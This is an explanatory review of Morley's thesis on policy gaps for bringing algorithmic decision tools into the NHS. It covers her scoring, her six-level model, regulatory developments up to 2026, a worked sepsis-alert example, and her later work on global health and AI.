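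The values requirements are much harder to turn into a programme. To protect collective provision, Morley wants the NHS to assess a new tool as it would a new screening programme. Assessors would ask what else the money could buy, whether a cheaper option exists, and whether patients and staff find the tool acceptable. Patient-centred care would require consent to its use, and a commitment to quality would require developers to register their evaluations in advance and report the results. Policy mostly offered general principles of transparency and fairness. Morley objects that patients can still have good reason to distrust a tool even when the health service is open about it.

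The score of 9 also reflects how Morley set the standard. The NHS is supposed to protect its values from "all trade-offs", but the screening test she recommends is largely about trade-offs, since money spent on one tool cannot be spent on other care. The three commitments are nearly the three scenarios in reverse, so they restate the aim more than they explain how to achieve it. In her later slides, she uses the values to organise the risks and lists delivery requirements only for the other five domains, which seems clearer.

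### How reliable are the scores?

Morley assigned every score herself and gives no rule for converting her findings from the documents into numbers. She calls the gap of 7 in management systems "moderate" in one chapter and "very wide" in the next. Policy barely addressed two of the three requirements for information, which scored 6, but gave some recognition to most of the requirements for process, which scored 8. Another researcher could reasonably have reversed those two scores. Morley was also not a neutral judge, because she had helped to write the code of conduct that later became one of the documents she assessed, a guide to good practice for digital health technologies.

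The scores measure what officials wrote, which may differ from practice. This matters most for the workforce score of 3, because Morley's interviewees and staff in the later chest-imaging programme described gaps in training and knowledge. A promise to train staff counts towards a low gap score even if no training takes place. Because "other resources" was dropped from the checklist, there is also no separate test of whether the NHS has the money to keep such promises.

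The mean of 6.5 is the least useful number because it gives the six domains equal weight and lets a good score in one make up for a bad score in another. Leaving out the workforce score would raise it to 7.2. Under Morley's logic of design, every requirement is necessary, so well-trained staff cannot make up for a tool that nobody has tested properly. The worst scores should therefore matter more than the average. Her lists of what policy lacks are more useful than any of the numbers, because a policymaker can act on a specific gap, such as the lack of a rule about local testing.

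### What has changed since June 2023

Regulation has progressed the most since Morley's search. According to the MHRA's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the general requirements of the 2002 device regulations cover the risk that an AI product is biased or fails to work on new groups of patients, and AI-specific guidance will follow. In September 2025 the agency set up a National Commission to advise on new rules. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reported that 73% of the 761 responses to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current framework was sufficient. People who answer such calls often have complaints, but the result matches Morley's assessment.

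The Commission reported on 10 September 2026. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* lists the Commission's main proposals as faster access to safe and effective AI, continuous monitoring of devices in real use, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients. Morley had found both monitoring and public information largely missing. On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

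So far this is mostly a commitment, since the response sets out initial priorities and next steps. However, the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the MHRA took a practical step the same day by opening applications for a third phase of AI Airlock, its scheme for testing ways to regulate AI devices. This phase will focus on keeping devices safe after they go on sale, which is also relevant to the process domain.

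Other parts of the evidence and data rules remain unsettled. The Health Innovation Network, whose members help the NHS adopt new technology, complained in *Aligning vision and reality* that the Commission's summary of evidence contained little on cost-effectiveness. It warned that without this, the NHS could approve tools that work technically but give poor value. Morley had wanted developers to set out costs and benefits at the start. The Health Research Authority, in *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), was still asking for greater clarity about when work on AI counts as research, which affects the permissions a hospital needs to use its records.

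On interpretability, NHS England now has a guide to decision support built around the five rights that Morley could not find in policy. Under it, hospitals should define the clinical problem with the staff who face it before choosing any software, and keep reviewing the software's advice as treatments change. It is guidance for local leaders, and most of its examples are alerts and prompts of the older kind. Some of its evidence is also weaker than Morley would accept. For instance, it credits an electronic delirium assessment at Salford Royal with identifying 34% more cases and shortening stays by 11%, but these figures come from a before-and-after comparison, which cannot show that the software caused the change.

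Medical Device Network's *MHRA establishes commission to advance AI deployment across the NHS* reported that about £10 billion of new funding would raise the NHS technology budget by almost 50%. The money could pay for better records and integration, but it would not by itself stop suppliers from locking out rivals.

Change is hardest to judge in the values domain. HTN reported that the Commission recommended more engagement with patients and the public, and more openness about where the NHS uses AI in their care. Engagement is closer to what Morley wanted than the general principles of 2023 were, but policy already emphasised transparency. The government's announcement, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, also presented the Commission as a way to make the NHS the world's "most AI-enabled" health system. A target for using more AI tools is difficult to reconcile with Morley's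 screening test, which would sometimes lead the NHS to decide against one.

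## Why policy falls short and what the final model proposes

Ministers could close many of the gaps Morley found by adding the missing commitments to their next strategy, but she expects the gaps would soon reopen because policymakers and the researchers she relies on disagree about what the technology is for. To show this, she uses policy scholar Carol Bacchi's "What's the problem represented to be?" method. The analyst works backwards from the solution a policy offers to what policymakers must have believed about the problem.

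### Four assumptions in the policy documents

One assumption is that the NHS can add algorithmic tools with only small changes to what it already has. Morley thinks records, software, training and regulation must change together, but the documents mostly dealt with them separately. In 2022, for example, the Department of Health and Social Care said that decision support inside an electronic record "will improve clinical outcomes and reduce unwarranted variation", as if buying the software were enough.

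Officials also tended to treat possible benefits as proven. The department promised better and cheaper testing "through the roll-out of iRefer", and Morley objects that "roll-out" implies a finished product. But iRefer is the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance on which scan to request, so the promise is weak evidence of how officials viewed trained models. Her better evidence of their optimism is the target date for a fully digital NHS, which moved from 2005 to 2011, then 2020, then 2025.

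The third assumption is that more information leads to better decisions. In 2021 the government's digital department set out its hope for a country "where data improves life for people across the UK", without explaining how. For information to help, a clinician has to notice it, understand it and judge whether it suits the patient, who then has to agree and be able to act on it. Morley found no policy on testing different formats for pop-ups, which is better evidence that officials overlooked these steps than the department's slogan, which is weak evidence of what they believed.

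Finally, officials assumed that regulation stifles innovation. The MHRA, the medical devices regulator, said in 2021 that it would ensure "friction is taken out of the market". Morley argues that good regulation helps new tools spread, because patients and clinicians want to know that somebody has checked them. The official position was more mixed than this, since the MHRA also planned to bring more software under its rules.

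### Did technology companies shape the policy?

Morley traces these assumptions to an epistemic community, the political scientist Peter Haas's term for a network of recognised experts whom policymakers rely on when a subject is new or technical. She describes two such communities, a scientific one of clinicians, academic researchers, social scientists and ethicists, and a technical one made up mainly of private companies that develop the tools. She thinks the technical community has more influence because its advice is easier to find and use, and because it suits a government that hopes AI will help the economy grow.

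Her most direct evidence is the Global AI Safety Summit, which Rishi Sunak announced in June 2023 after meeting the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The announcement included quotes from executives at five technology companies. This shows that companies had access to the prime minister, but the summit was not about the NHS, and it came too late to explain policies from earlier years. On health policy, one research software engineer told Morley it had been "incredibly difficult" to get NHS England to listen.

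Morley also asked interviewees what success would look like. Clinicians and researchers wanted joined-up records and help with a few specific decisions, while people from technology companies imagined constant monitoring and a "National Wellness Service". She considers the policymakers' answers very similar to the companies'. Some were, but one policymaker wanted "economy, efficiency, and effectiveness", and another wanted to know which services were needed and what they should cost. People running a health service on a fixed budget would probably give answers like these two even if no one had lobbied them.

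Electoral pressure could explain much of the rest. A minister can announce a new AI tool within months, but cleaning up patient records may take longer than a parliamentary term, and few voters would notice. Researchers had some influence too, as the government adopted the Goldacre Review's central idea of secure platforms for research.

Morley gives good evidence that the assumptions were in policy, but not that companies put them there. Meeting records, early drafts or consultation responses might have supplied that evidence. The cause matters because her remedy is to get everyone to agree on a purpose, and agreement would not help much if the real obstacles were money and the electoral timetable.

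### The shared function and the six levels

To find that common purpose, Morley first writes 14 rules meant to keep the four assumptions out. Under these rules, for instance, the system should have a narrow scope and offer second opinions rather than decisions. She then asks what its users would accept:

- Clinicians want it to fill gaps in their knowledge that they have identified themselves.
- Patients want information they can trust when they and their doctor make a decision together.
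- Managers want to find out where the NHS is not following well-established good practice, and why.

Morley argues that the system should maximise the utility, usability, efficacy and trustworthiness of existing NHS information to meet clearly identified needs. She counts something as an information need only if it has a clear purpose and there is good evidence that the information helps to achieve it; otherwise, she calls it an information want.

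This function is the third of six levels in the finished model:

1. The goal is a learning healthcare system.
2. To reach it, the NHS must introduce algorithmic tools in a way that is technically feasible, socially acceptable, ethically justifiable and legally compliant.
3. This depends on an information infrastructure that serves the shared function.
4. The infrastructure must meet the six vision requirements, such as validated outcomes.
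5. These depend on 23 delivery requirements, such as good data quality.
6. Government and the NHS meet those through 24 policy actions.

Morley does not give one-line definitions of the four terms in the function, but her use of them suggests these meanings:

| Term | Meaning | Test of success | Vision requirements | Policy actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | Staff can record, reach and use the information in their normal work | Technically feasible | Robust information exchange | 5 |
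| Utility | It answers a question clinicians really have, reliably and clearly | Socially acceptable | Epistemic certainty | 3 |
| Trustworthiness | Patients and clinicians have good reason to rely on it | Ethically justifiable | Actively protected values, autonomous staff | 7 |
| Efficacy | Evidence shows that using it achieves its purpose | Legally compliant | Validated outcomes, meaningful accountability | 9 |

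The last pairing is awkward because a tool can comply with the law without helping anyone. The word "existing" is also a problem, since some of the policy actions call for information that the NHS does not routinely collect, such as patients' values and preferences. Morley wrote the rules to remove the companies' assumptions, and she rejects the continuous risk screening that some companies wanted, so the function is not much of a compromise. She did not test whether both communities would accept the result.

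Policymakers can read the model downwards to see what a strategy should cover, or upwards to check a proposal. Morley reads it upwards to assess the Federated Data Platform, a central system NHS England was then buying to combine data from many organisations. NHS England listed five uses, including vaccination, supply chains and "population health management". Morley found no clear purpose in any of them and no evidence that the data would help, so she classed the platform as an information want. Its expected value had risen from £240 million to £480 million. Her verdict seems fair for population health management but harsh for vaccination, which is fairly specific even if the NHS already had a system for it.

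### What the policy actions would change

Morley proposes that the NHS keep detailed records in a few well-maintained databases. Developers would send their models there for training and would never receive the records. This would leave a log of who had used which data. Morley says there would be "no risk" of anyone seeing the data or using it for another purpose. That is too strong, because a trained model can sometimes reveal details of the records it learned from, so someone would have to check it before it left the database.

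In Morley's final model, frontline staff would identify a need before anyone built a tool. This should prevent tools from being built only because a dataset was available, but staff might miss problems they rarely see, such as a group of patients not reaching the clinic. Morley also wants NHS organisations to be required to adopt any tool approved by NICE, the national guidance body, if they have the need it addresses. It is hard to see how this requirement fits with demand that starts with frontline staff.

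Morley's model would protect clinicians' right to override advice they thought wrong for a patient, and would combine this with feedback tailored to each clinician. The software would treat a doctor's single departure from a rule as a considered exception, but consistent departures as a likely gap in her knowledge. That could be unfair to a specialist with unusual patients. It would also require a log of each doctor's decisions, and some of Morley's interviewees already feared that managers would use the tools to monitor them.

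The final model would put every tool through the same NHS testing process. "In silico" testing would run the tool on a computer, using data from different periods and hospitals, and "in socio" testing would examine what happens when staff and patients use it. Developers would have to publish the results and could not choose the test that made their product look best. A travelling team of data scientists would help hospitals adjust tools to their own patients.

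Tools would be modular, so each hospital could choose which parts to use and when they should interrupt clinicians. A hospital might have the software check every triage decision by a newly qualified doctor, but alert a consultant only about rare diseases or severe drug interactions.

### An illustrative sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital is considering a trained model that predicts which ward patients will develop sepsis in the next six hours. This example is not from the thesis.

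The hospital would start with the function. The purpose is clear, since staff want to treat sepsis earlier. Showing that the alert would help is harder, because the hospital probably already uses a simple score based on vital signs. The new model might perform well on old records because it had learned that doctors order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis. It would then mostly flag patients staff were already worried about.

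Utility also depends on the number of false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the algorithm catches 16 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, staff would receive 114 alerts, of which only about one in seven would be correct. Under Morley's model, clinicians should help decide whether this is worth the interruptions. The hospital could raise the threshold for an alert, but it would miss more cases.

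The vision and delivery requirements add several conditions:

- The alert gets up-to-date readings from every relevant record system, without an extra login.
- Staff can see which readings caused the alert, and they can override it.
- The hospital chooses its outcomes in advance, such as deaths and time to antibiotics. It first runs the model without showing staff the alerts, and then compares wards with and without it.
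- It checks accuracy separately for different groups of patients, and involves patients in deciding how to use the tool.
- The developer has registered the software as a medical device, and everyone knows who must respond to an alert and who is liable for a mistake.

The policy actions would make much of this routine, for example by giving the hospital a standard testing process and a visiting data scientist. Once the alert was on, the hospital would keep measuring its effects and use the results to improve it, as a learning healthcare system should. But the model has no pass mark for judging whether, for example, one correct alert in seven is good enough, and no guidance on what to do if the tool works well overall but poorly for one ethnic group.

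### The limits Morley admits

Morley acknowledges that the model is still fairly abstract, that people could interpret its requirements in different ways, and that the requirements are necessary but not sufficient. To find out what would be sufficient, she suggests consulting on ideas such as an NHS testing centre, an approved "app store" of tools, and a forum where clinicians could submit their needs.

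Nobody had piloted the finished model or reviewed it independently. Morley proposes a trial with one integrated care board, a body that plans NHS services for a local area. She expects that her own interests led her to emphasise privacy and that her interviewees were keener on the idea than most people would be. Few of them disagreed with any of her recommendations.

Morley's other doubts are about the NHS itself. Nobody knew whether algorithmic tools would save more than they cost, and the tools could divert money and staff from something more effective. Existing habits might also make change on this scale almost impossible. These doubts are serious because the 24 actions would need a great deal of money and skilled labour, and she does not estimate their cost or say which should come first.

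### From the NHS to global health

Some of the model's ideas are older than the thesis. In 2019, Morley and Floridi argued in *How to design a governable digital health ecosystem* that the NHS should consider how technology affects the whole system as well as individual patients. They pointed out that successful trusts received extra money, which they could invest in new technology, while struggling trusts fell further behind. They adopted Vayena and colleagues' (2018) five conditions for good governance: data access, data protection, accountability, evidence and trust. The first four reappear in some form among the thesis's requirements. For trust, they wanted the public involved throughout the design, and this involvement later became one of the 24 policy actions.

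After the thesis, Morley moved to Yale. Her abstract for a March 2024 talk (University of Oxford, *Designing an Algorithmically Enhanced NHS*, 2024) still focused on what the NHS would need. That November she took part in a symposium in Venice with more than 40 experts on AI and global health. The resulting paper, *Global Health in the Age of AI* (Morley, Hine and colleagues, 2025), reduced the six vision requirements to five. It combined epistemic certainty with staff autonomy, and validated outcomes with accountability, and added environmental sustainability.

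The added requirement, sustainability, is "necessary" only if success is defined to include it, because a sepsis alert could save lives however much electricity it used. The list of requirements therefore depends partly on the values of whoever draws it up, and it could keep growing.

Fondazione Giorgio Cini's *Global Health in the Age of AI* (2026) reprints the paper with tables that repeat many of the thesis's policy actions. Morley has changed her position on explainability. In her thesis, she proposed making it a standard and ideally mandatory requirement. The paper warns that techniques for explaining AI often give "false hope", and recommends instead advice that clinicians can interpret and act on.

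The paper also covers large language models, which generate text and can answer many kinds of question. Researchers often score them on how closely their wording matches a reference text, which does not show whether the medical content is right. Software that writes up consultations may invent a diagnosis or record a test that never took place. In one study the paper cites, GPT-4 answered every question about medical emergencies with the kind of specific advice that would legally make it a medical device, and Llama-3 did so in 52% of its responses. Both models are now old, but the regulatory problem remains because most public chatbots fall outside the usual definition of a medical device.

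In her thesis, Morley assumed that an NHS organisation would decide whether to switch a tool on, and so could test it first. That does not always hold for generative AI, because a GP can open a public chatbot without the practice approving it, connecting it to the record or checking it on local patients. The 2025 paper cites a survey in which 20% of British GPs used generative AI in their routine work. The thesis also cited an estimate that "AI clinicians" might be at least 25 years away, which now looks much too long.

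In her slides, Morley calls for "anticipatory ethics", which means asking, before a tool is built, whose values it reflects and what will happen when a patient disagrees with it. In a newer essay in the Fondazione Giorgio Cini volume, Morley and Floridi go further and question the purpose of the tools, arguing that developers have concentrated too much on personalised medicine and should do more to improve the health of whole populations. The thesis included public health planning in its shared function, but most of its policy actions concerned advice about individual patients. Morley and Floridi now want patients, clinicians and others to help write new requirements for population health, which would reopen the question of function that the thesis tried to settle.
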